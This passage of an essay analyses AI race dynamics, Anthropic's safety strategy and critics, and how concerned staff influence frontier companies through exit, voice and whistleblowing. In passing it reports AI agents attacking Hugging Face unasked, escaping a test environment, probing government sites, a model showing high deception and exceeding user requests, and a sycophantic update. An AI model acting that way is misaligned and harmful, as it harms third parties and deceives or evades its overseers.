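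With more competitors, UNSAFE spreads under a wider range of conditions, because one reckless developer is enough to beat all the careful ones. This favours withdrawal. But the model also includes conditional developers, which start SAFE and then copy their rival's last move. They stay careful while their rival is careful, but become reckless if that rival leaves and only a reckless one remains.

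People do seem to behave conditionally. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 172 pairs of participants play a version of this game. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, who later ran the same game with language models, list a player's payoffs for each round:

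| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won 100 but could lose everything. The chance of that grew with their share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. They found no significant difference, and a player's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the evidence is weaker because, when both players had just played Safe, the effect of being ahead was statistically significant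 in only one of the two fullest models.

If companies behave this way, a careful competitor's exit has two opposing effects. The remaining developer gains a comfortable lead, which should make it take fewer risks, but it loses a rival whose good behaviour it might have copied. We cannot tell from the experiment which effect is larger, because no participant could leave. Participants also played for themselves, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

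### What a slower race buys

Developers in *Racing to the Precipice* and the SAFE/UNSAFE game cannot learn to make AI safer as time passes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes this learning, and it is the only reason to slow down in that model. Three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, and a year of that research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds.

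In Gan's model, three racing companies each put 50% of their computing power into capabilities research, finish in 18 months, and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan takes the 75% figure from a published scenario rather than estimating it. If one company nearly stops its capabilities research, the other two reduce their share only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three nearly stop under a common rule, the race takes 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. One company's restraint achieves about 27% of what the common rule would.

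Even that depends on the size of the prize. If it were smaller than Gan assumes, rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. Gan also assumes that all the companies are equally careful, so the fall to 57% leaves out the care a safer company would have brought to the final system. Nor does one company's safety research help another in the model. Those omissions could easily reverse the result. In a separate calculation where all the companies learn about safety a quarter more slowly, racing carries a risk of 89%. A company whose published research produced much of the industry's safety progress could therefore do harm by closing, even if its rivals slowed down.

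In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and there is danger only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. A leader that slows to the pace of safety knowledge lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe for good, but if it races on, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. In one numerical example of such a race, the leader earns 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once. That is only a 1.5% difference, so a company that cared even a little about the public might slow down anyway.

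In some equilibria of race models, both firms stay slow because each threatens to start racing again if the other does. A company that has dismissed its capabilities staff and sold its computers cannot make that threat. Slowing down while keeping the ability to resume may therefore restrain a rival more than leaving the race would.

The two models also differ on openness. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build up a lasting lead before its rival notices. The results differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't react to what they learn. Real companies have months to react, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can respond to each other is more realistic here.

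### Researchers and governments

All these models treat a company as a single decision-maker. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models individual researchers instead. A population of 100 works in groups, such as laboratories, and each researcher either follows an ethical norm or breaks it. Following it means giving up a fraction c of what the researcher has. If too few people in a group follow the norm, everyone in that group faces an expected loss. Researchers tend to copy colleagues who are doing better.

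One more follower changes the outcome only if the group is exactly one short of the number it needs. So following the norm is worthwhile for someone who counts only their own payoff if the chance of this, multiplied by the loss, is greater than the cost, c. Suppose the loss is half of what a researcher has and the cost is a tenth, so the chance must be above 20%. If each of the others follows the norm with a probability of 50%, the chance is 37.5% in a group of five that needs three followers, and about 18% in a group of 20 that needs ten. LaCroix and Mohseni find that norms survive best in small groups, when they cost little, need few followers and protect against a loss that people think is likely and serious.

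A departure can have a sudden effect inside a team. If exactly three of five people insist on a safety check and the company replaces one of them with someone who doesn't care, the check may disappear, though it would survive if four had insisted on it. LaCroix and Mohseni also think that norms spread more easily when people can choose whom they work with, because those who follow the norms gather in the same teams. That helps the teams they join but means fewer of them remain in the teams they leave.

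The model fits everyday research ethics better than it fits extinction risk. In the model, each group suffers only for its own failures, but an AI catastrophe would hit everyone. The whole field is therefore one very large group when it comes to that risk, and selfish researchers have the least reason to follow the norm in very large groups.

Governments are mostly missing from race models. Han and colleagues include a fixed chance that someone catches an UNSAFE developer, but no government that changes the rules in response to the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose between racing and a moratorium, but it leaves out companies. Officials might respond to a real withdrawal by restraining the remaining companies, or by helping them make up the lost ground.

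In Gan's figures, one company's near-stop lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, while a common rule lowers it by 69. If stopping left no chance of such a rule, a company would do more good by staying in the race as long as staying gave it better than about a one-in-four chance of bringing the rule about. If stopping made the rule more likely, the case for stopping would be far stronger than it is from the 18-point reduction alone.

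## The case for a safety-focused company, and the case against it

Dario Amodei and Anthropic's other founders left OpenAI because they thought it took the dangers of AI too lightly, and then set up a company to build the same technology. Anthropic calls this "a calculated bet" in a statement quoted by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Anthropic believes that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to less careful ones.

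Many concerned researchers joined Anthropic on the strength of this argument. It needs four premises:

- If Anthropic did not build powerful AI, others would do so at about the same time.
- Anthropic is more careful than those others, and commercial pressure will not change that.
- A careful company at the front lowers the overall risk, either because its system arrives first or because it changes how rivals build theirs.
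- This benefit is greater than the harm of adding another strong competitor to the race.

The first premise is easy to believe in late 2026, when several companies are close together at the frontier. It was a bolder assumption when Anthropic began, and Anthropic may have helped make it true by giving its rivals a competitor to catch up with. The statement leaves out the last premise, which is the one critics attack most.

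The third premise can support two different strategies. If safety depends on whose system arrives first, as in the earlier example of two developers, Anthropic has to win. If it depends on setting an example, Anthropic only has to be near enough to the front for rivals to take notice. Amodei (2026) defends the second strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, that rivals have a reason to match good practices because those practices attract good staff, and that published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry.

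His main example is recruitment. When candidates tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

That is some evidence that rivals will copy whatever helps them hire, but much weaker evidence that they would copy something expensive, such as holding back a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters.

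### A good job at a bad company

Carlsmith accepted part of Anthropic's argument when he joined the company. He thought it was good for the world in expectation, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. Frontier companies are unusually well placed to do useful things such as studying the most capable models and publishing the results, demonstrating frightening model behaviour, supporting regulation and pauses, and raising the alarm at the right moment. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that they outweighed its part in speeding up the race. The AI landscape looked worse to him when he imagined it without Anthropic.

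The thought experiment is harder than it sounds because, as Carlsmith points out, it requires imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be doing safety research elsewhere, and others might be making a rival's models more powerful. He also distrusts any scenario where Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. That is a large qualification, because supporting a pause could be one of the most valuable actions on his list and also one of the most expensive.

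Carlsmith does not think his choice depends on getting this calculation right. He knows safety researchers at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to work there. Employees usually strengthen whatever their employer is already doing, so people who work for a harmful employer have good reason to expect their own work to do harm. But a particular person's work can reduce the harm a company does, for example by finding a dangerous flaw in a model, even if the company ought not to exist.

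Even if working at Anthropic has good consequences, Carlsmith sees two remaining questions. One is whether a moral duty forbids taking part regardless of the results. The other comes from decision theories under which people should take account of others who reason as they do, and follow the policy they would want all of them to follow. Carlsmith does not work through either question in detail. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that Hubinger and other safety researchers at Anthropic, such as Ethan Perez, are doing the right thing. If that intuition is reliable, the company being harmful is not enough to show that nobody should work there.

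This modest conclusion refutes a blanket rule, but it offers little support to a researcher whose job is less clearly useful than Hubinger's. Carlsmith admits that his own job might be one of those. He helps write the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and he concedes that most of the danger may come from models that don't follow such documents.

He also considers whether the same decision theories imply that Anthropic itself should stop, since each company in a prisoner's dilemma would want all of them to stop. He thinks not, because some competitors seem set on racing whatever anyone else does, so their choices do not depend on the kind of reasoning Anthropic would follow. This reply would lose much of its force if the main competitors turned out to be willing to stop together.

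Carlsmith believes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence with present knowledge. He thinks the only viable justification for trying is that someone else may build it anyway. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if no other company does, and turn to advocacy and public safety research. He wishes he were more confident that it would.

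### How being safer becomes a duty to stay ahead

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before publishing an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, in late November 2026. Zarkesh (2026) accepts that the founders were sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but argues that believing Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good with AI gives an altruist a strong reason to keep it ahead. A safety measure that might end Anthropic's lead then looks bad for the world as well as for the business, which makes it easier to justify giving the measure up. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind. Jacob Coxon described the same pattern when resigning, according to Vesti.az's *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»*.

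Zarkesh thinks this helps explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. According to the letter, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

According to the letter, competition also weakened Anthropic's safety policies. The company removed a commitment to pause its capabilities work under certain conditions, even if it had to do so alone. It also decided to end zero data retention, under which it does not keep customers' data, but then reversed that decision. Zarkesh counts the reversal as a concession to competition, presumably because stored records make misuse easier to detect.

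There is a respectable argument against a fixed commitment to pause. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, speaking for himself in an interview, said he would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask what a pause could achieve. If Anthropic announced that it was stopping, this might create the political will for regulation, or people might laugh and keep racing. Test scores can't show in advance which would happen. But without a commitment, the decision is left to people who have come to see staying ahead as a duty, and that bias is what the commitment would have been most useful against.

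Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by pushing the frontier forward itself, by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement, and by helping Chinese developers, who can train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, a technique called distillation.

Zarkesh is even more worried about cooperation. Much of Anthropic's justification for pushing the frontier is that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. If it thought better of OpenAI, its own speed would be harder to defend on safety grounds, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Individuals are also prone to motivated reasoning, because people who have built their identity around altruism find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be doing harm. Zarkesh did not recognise the extent of this until after leaving.

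An incentive to distrust OpenAI does not show that the distrust is mistaken. Zarkesh acknowledges that the distrust has historical causes, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter. People who have left Anthropic also have a motive to conclude that the company does harm, because that makes their choice look better. The letter is therefore better evidence of how the argument feels to an insider than of whether Anthropic's net effect is bad.

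The letter's praise for Anthropic is more persuasive because it comes from a critic. Zarkesh credits the company with setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable alignment research, raising awareness of the risks and working with politicians on regulation. The regulatory work includes supporting state laws that make companies publish their safety practices, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Zarkesh also gives the company "a great deal of credit" for recent sacrifices it made alone. Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside the company, delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety.

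### The suicide region and the Saviour's Trap

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains a formal version of the loop that Zarkesh describes. Two players are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I and gets a system worth V, provided that it is safe, which has probability π. If it is not safe, both players suffer a loss D. Suppose that the follower gets no share of the prize. The two payoffs are then

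leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison, as in Conitzer's game with a shared risk. Leading is therefore better than following whenever V is above I/π. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. The paper calls the range between those two values the suicide region, where players rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

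If π = 80%, I = 8 and D = 200, in arbitrary units, a player would rather lead than follow once the system is worth more than 10, but deploying has a positive expected value only if it is worth more than 60. If the system is worth 30, the leader expects −24 and the follower −40, while both would get zero if nobody deployed. Doubling D raises the upper limit from 60 to 110 and leaves the lower one at 10, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which a player would rather lead than follow despite an expected loss.

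The Saviour's Trap appears when each player believes that its own system would be safer than its rival's. Leading then has an extra attraction, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. The paper calls this the saviour premium. If a player puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 70%, the example changes as follows:

| Player's belief | Loss from ruin | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | Gain from leading |
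|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally safe | 200 | −24 | −40 | 16 |
| Both equally safe | 400 | −64 | −80 | 16 |
| Own system safer | 200 | −24 | −60 | 36 |
| Own system safer | 400 | −64 | −120 | 56 |

A larger catastrophe is a stronger reason to hurry only for a player who thinks it is safer than its rival. With a loss of 200, thinking itself just over four percentage points safer is enough to make that player deploy a system with no economic value to keep the rival from going first. The people most afraid of AI can therefore have the strongest motive to race.

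Two players cannot each be safer than the other, so at least one of them is racing because of a false belief. The other may be right, in which case the premium measures a real benefit, but hurrying can destroy that benefit. In the model, the chance of safety rises with research time, quickly at first and then more slowly. A developer that would have an 80% chance of safety with its full research time drops to about 70% if it cuts that time by a quarter, and loses the advantage that was its reason for hurrying.

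The result depends on the strong assumption that a player who does not lead must follow. The paper contrasts this with an earlier model in which players choose before the race begins, and restraint can be stable if the danger is large enough. The suicide region thus describes what happens once neither side believes that the other might wait. Sharing the prize, as under a windfall clause, also discourages racing. If the follower in the example got 40% of the prize, a player would want to lead only once the system was worth more than 50, so neither would rush at 30. Such a deal needs trust, and Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's reasons for racing weaken it.

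### Amodei's reply

The paper names Amodei as an example of someone who races because he thinks his company is safer. Amodei rejects this description in the November essay, writing that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He admits there is "a real tension", because the leading company can pull others upwards more strongly, but being ahead also accelerates the whole field. He thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but that its record still supports the strategy.

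In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argues for reducing the danger of racing by slowing AI development without stopping it. He says he changed course because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now he believes that even one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

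His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

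The November essay also proposes legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that the delay is very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

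Anthropic may give up a lot, but the effect on the race is probably small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate the effects. Because the rest of the company's research would continue, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. A 14-day waiting period, if maintained throughout, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the version required by law would postpone it by about two months. These are medians of very wide ranges. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likened the voluntary offer to driving at 85 km/h instead of 90 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

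Amodei calls a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. His first reason has the same form as the Saviour's Trap, with China in place of OpenAI. A company that disowns a race against other companies still has a motive to race if a government that must not win is close behind.

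### Where the two sides part

Amodei and Zarkesh both think that an unrestrained race is dangerous, that companies need to slow down together and that Anthropic's safety work has been valuable. They disagree about whether the good Anthropic does as a leading company exceeds the harm of its being one. Amodei thinks its example improves its rivals more than its speed provokes them, while Zarkesh thinks it has provoked them and then made agreement with them harder. According to IT之家, the letter criticises Amodei for giving an important safety disclosure by OpenAI only one sentence in an essay, and Zarkesh comments that it is difficult to lead by example after alienating the people one hoped to influence. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could give up some speed and keep much of its influence, since Amodei grants that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that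 is not in the lead.

Other critics doubt that Anthropic's level of care would be enough even if everyone copied it. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to seek one. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's approach looks good if the problem mainly calls for competent people who care about safety, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if it calls for much more. In the second case, raising a rival to Anthropic's standard would gain little to offset the harm of accelerating AI.

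Talks about pacing could provide some evidence in the dispute between Amodei and Zarkesh. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as a possible basis for common limits. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, since companies guard such figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that others would publish theirs. According to the letter, however, the measure is only a rough guide to danger and may favour OpenAI. If Anthropic accepted a workable limit that made it give up the lead, that would be strong evidence against Zarkesh's account. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because any limit will be open to reasonable objections, and Zarkesh doubts that even Anthropic could distinguish its safety objections from its competitive ones.

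## Influence from inside, and who remains when concerned staff leave

Zarkesh criticised Anthropic after leaving it, while Hubinger and Marks voiced their fears about AI and kept their jobs there. The economist Albert Hirschman gave these responses their usual names, exit and voice, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when a firm, school or government they rely on gets worse. Exit means leaving, and voice means staying to complain, argue or organise. Either can push an organisation to improve, but exit can also weaken voice.

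### How exit helps and hurts voice

Managers listen to complaints partly because the person complaining might leave. Suppose a researcher asks for a safety test that would cost the company $1 million in delays, and losing this researcher would cost it $3 million. A company that cares only about money will run the test if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the researcher will resign over a refusal. If it is sure the researcher will stay, the request has to succeed on its merits. Once the researcher has left, running the test can't recover the $3 million, so the company no longer has that reason to agree. The resignation may still help if it makes a colleague's later threat to quit more believable.

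Hirschman's book grew out of a case in which exit did harm. Nigeria's state railway was losing business to lorries, even for peanuts carried some 800 miles to port, a distance over which trains should have been cheaper. Hirschman argued that this competition had made the railway less likely to improve, contrary to what economists would expect. The customers with most reason to complain had switched to lorries, and the railway's managers hardly felt their departure because the government covered its losses. An AI company that can easily refill a post has similarly little reason to worry about a resignation.

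Hirschman's other main example is state schools. When they decline, the parents who care most about education are the first to pay for private ones, but they would also have fought hardest to improve the state schools. A researcher who gives up a frontier company's salary to do safety work elsewhere is in a similar position. He also observed that Latin American rulers were often happy for their opponents to go into exile, and executives who find their safety staff tiresome may likewise welcome their resignations.

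Loyalty, in Hirschman's scheme, delays exit and so gives voice time to work. But he saw a trap in it when an organisation's harm also reaches people who have left. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. Because leaving brings no escape, staying to prevent something worse seems sensible, and more so as things get worse. Hirschman had in mind the officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in Lyndon Johnson's government. Their colleagues came to treat them as permitted doubters, whose objections everyone could predict and therefore discount. Extinction is an extreme case of such a harm, so concerned researchers are especially exposed to this trap.

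Hirschman described how these things can happen but did not measure how often they do. Keith Dowding and colleagues reviewed three decades of research on his ideas in 2000 and found the empirical support disappointing. His argument also assumes that the people who leave would have spoken up if they had stayed, which won't be true of everyone.

### What ten departures do to a staff of 100

Suppose a company has 100 staff, of whom 30 are concerned. Ten of the 30 resign, and the company replaces them from a pool in which one person in ten is concerned. On average, one of the replacements will be concerned, so the number of concerned staff falls by nine, to 21. In general, if k concerned people leave and a fraction q of their replacements are concerned, the number falls by k(1 − q). If 80% of the replacements were concerned, as might happen when a company hires for a safety team, it would fall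 by only two.

If the newcomers are just as skilled, the company does as much research as before. How much the change in staff matters depends on how the company makes decisions:

| Way of deciding | With 30 concerned | With 21 concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five randomly chosen reviewers can block a launch: chance that at least one is concerned | 84% | 70% |
| Three of the five must agree to block it: chance that at least three are concerned | 16% | 6% |
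| All 100 vote: share of the other staff that the concerned must win over to get 51 votes | 30% | 38% |
| One executive decides | No direct effect | No direct effect |

When any reviewer can veto a launch, departures matter less because one remaining concerned reviewer is enough to block it. When a panel needs a majority, departures cut its chance of blocking the launch by more than half. Few companies vote on launches, but the third row is a fair guide to how hard it is to gather support for a petition or internal campaign. Where one executive decides, the number of concerned staff matters only if the executive listens to them or fears losing them.

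These figures don't account for differences among concerned people. If Hirschman is right, the ten who leave will tend to be those who care most, so the 20 who remain may also be less outspoken. Seniority matters too, because losing one head of safety who can delay a launch may change more than losing nine engineers who can't.

A small safety team is the most vulnerable to departures. Suppose it has 12 members, all concerned, and 10 leave. If the company fills the posts from the general pool, three of the 12 will be concerned, which may be too few to run a demanding test or to argue for its results. Outsiders might not notice. Neel Nanda, who leads a safety research team at Google DeepMind, pointed out in 2025 that companies employ many people to make models follow instructions. Most of them think little about catastrophic risk, but a company could easily present their work to policymakers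 as alignment research.

According to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, many safety-focused employees, some of them very senior, left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 after losing confidence that its leaders would give safety enough priority. They left because their pressure from inside had already failed, so it is far from clear that they would have prevented the company's later failures by staying.

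### Safety research and release decisions

One argument for doing safety research inside a company is that it's easier to get the company to use the results. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* explains that an outside researcher needs somebody at the company to read the work, find it convincing and change what they are doing, while an inside researcher has a manager whose job includes persuading the relevant people. The post adds that this doesn't always work, and that most promising lines of safety research began outside the frontier companies.

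OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a good example of the short route. The company had let some staff use a model that could work on its own for long periods, and they ran into failures that the company's standard tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's behaviour on long tasks, added monitoring of the whole sequence of the model's actions and gave users more control before it restored limited access. Outsiders could not have done this because they did not have the model. However, the account comes from OpenAI itself. It also appeared in the same month that the attack on Hugging Face became public, so the improvements clearly did not make the company's models safe in general.

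The best-known failure to influence a company from inside concerns computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then broke up the team. If two such senior people could not get the company to keep a public promise, a new recruit should not expect to.

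A more encouraging case is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to drop the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Dropping the release risked losing business. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the decision came just before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic.

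It is unclear whether staff pressure led OpenAI to cancel the model. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. OpenAI employees evidently produced the test results behind the decision, and one of them publicly defended it. But no published account describes reluctant executives giving way to their staff, and executives who saw bad test results might have made the same decision without any pressure.

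They had other reasons to be careful. In August, OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal tests. Three days before the Astra decision, OpenAI halted training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) also describes pressure on AI companies from lawmakers and experts to slow down. On the day the Astra decision became public, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the previous Astra model had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

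The Astra case is good evidence that safety testing by employees can affect a release, but weak evidence that employees can make a company act against its wishes. A concerned tester adds little to a routine test with a fixed pass mark, but may make more difference in deciding what to test for and whether an odd result deserves another week's work.

OpenAI overrode that kind of judgement in April 2025, when it released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Some of its expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. But the formal tests looked good and users in a trial liked the model, so the company released it. It withdrew the update within days and later admitted that it should have given the testers' impressions more weight. In the Astra case the warning came from test scores, which are harder to dismiss than a feeling that something is wrong.

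### Arguing with executives

Two OpenAI employees warned top executives about security months before the company's agents attacked other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which carried an investigation by *The New York Times*. According to a Chinese summary of the investigation, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), the two wrote in emails that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models well enough during tests, and executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees say the company added no further safeguards.

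The agents later broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. A spokesman said that OpenAI takes every safety concern seriously and has channels for reporting concerns. Those channels evidently got the warning to people with the power to act. They did not act on it because doing so would have delayed a release.

Clear successes are harder to find, partly because an executive who accepts an argument in a meeting rarely says so publicly. The best-documented one dates from 2018, when Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Several thousand signed a letter, about a dozen resigned, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Exit and voice worked together, as Hirschman would have hoped, but Google removed the weapons pledge in February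 2025.

The two cases differ in what the employees could threaten. Thousands of Google staff had signed a public letter, and the company had reason to fear more resignations. The two people at OpenAI had only a good argument, made in private, against a deadline. OpenAI's staff as a whole do have power. Sam Altman is still chief executive because they supported him when the board dismissed him in 2023, but they were using their power to protect the company's leader.

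### Knowing early and telling someone

Insiders may also learn of a danger before anyone else and be able to warn the world. Rogero, who opposes taking jobs at frontier companies, is sympathetic to this idea but has three doubts. First, companies keep their most sensitive information for senior staff and will restrict it further as the stakes rise. Second, a whistleblower can usually give only one warning, because even a company that cannot fire them can move them away from sensitive work. Third, there may never be a single moment when the danger becomes obvious, so someone saving their warning for the right time may wait too long.

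The warnings at OpenAI are a useful test of these doubts. The two employees knew how well the company monitored its tests, which the people who run tests can see for themselves. The published accounts do not give their rank, but seniority may matter more for learning about a company's plans than for noticing its sloppiness. They also had more than one chance to give a warning. When their emails to executives failed, they could still talk to reporters anonymously. Rogero's point about a single warning applies best to a public accusation under one's own name.

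His doubt about timing is more convincing. Before an attack, an email saying that monitoring is too thin looks like an ordinary complaint about workload and deadlines, and it looks prophetic only afterward. The press published the story only after the agents had escaped. Had the employees gone to reporters in the spring, they would have lost much of their credibility over something most readers would have found minor.

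Reporting a problem can also put a researcher's job at risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote to its board in 2023 about what he considered poor protection against foreign spies. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He has said the memo was a major reason, while the company says his security concerns did not lead to his departure. Disclosure by people who had already left OpenAI worked better the following month. The company had been using financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Soon after *Vox* published the terms, the company began telling former employees that it would not hold them to those agreements.

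People who stay now have some legal protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem.

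These protections have gaps. They cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models may have to rely on more general employment law. They apply to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people with responsibility inside the company, but not to the press. The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, and thin monitoring probably would not meet that standard before anything had gone wrong. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, is broader in one respect. It can also protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act, or when there is an imminent danger to the public.

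SB 53 does help with Rogero's problem of timing. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and lets the state fine them for not following them. An employee who sees the company skip a step it promised to take can point to that promise without having to prove that a catastrophe is near. This works only for dangers the company thought to write down, and it gives companies a reason to promise less.

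### Should insiders say publicly that they want the race to stop?

A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong urged concerned people at frontier companies to say publicly that they would prefer an international halt to the race. It also urged others to be sceptical of the motives of anyone who took such a job and kept quiet. Nanda disagreed, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, argued with him at length.

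Nanda does not think that a ban is politically achievable or that current alignment methods are hopeless. He expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to cost him influence at Google DeepMind. He worried that senior people would come to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers and stop listening to them. He worried less that the company would fire anyone, since that would create a martyr. He also doubted that the statements would achieve much. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of the field, had already made similar ones, and Nanda would have been shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, could be persuaded to join in.

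Soares replied that policymakers are unsure whether the race and its dangers are real, and look to the people doing the work for a signal. If those people stay silent to protect their influence because they expect the world not to respond, he argued, the world gets no signal and doesn't respond. He distinguished between saying that AI carries a lot of risk, which companies already do, and saying "please shut everyone down including me". Elected officials had told him they noticed the absence of the second message. He thought that even 12 respected people speaking out at one company could make it easier for their colleagues, and eventually the company's leaders, to do the same.

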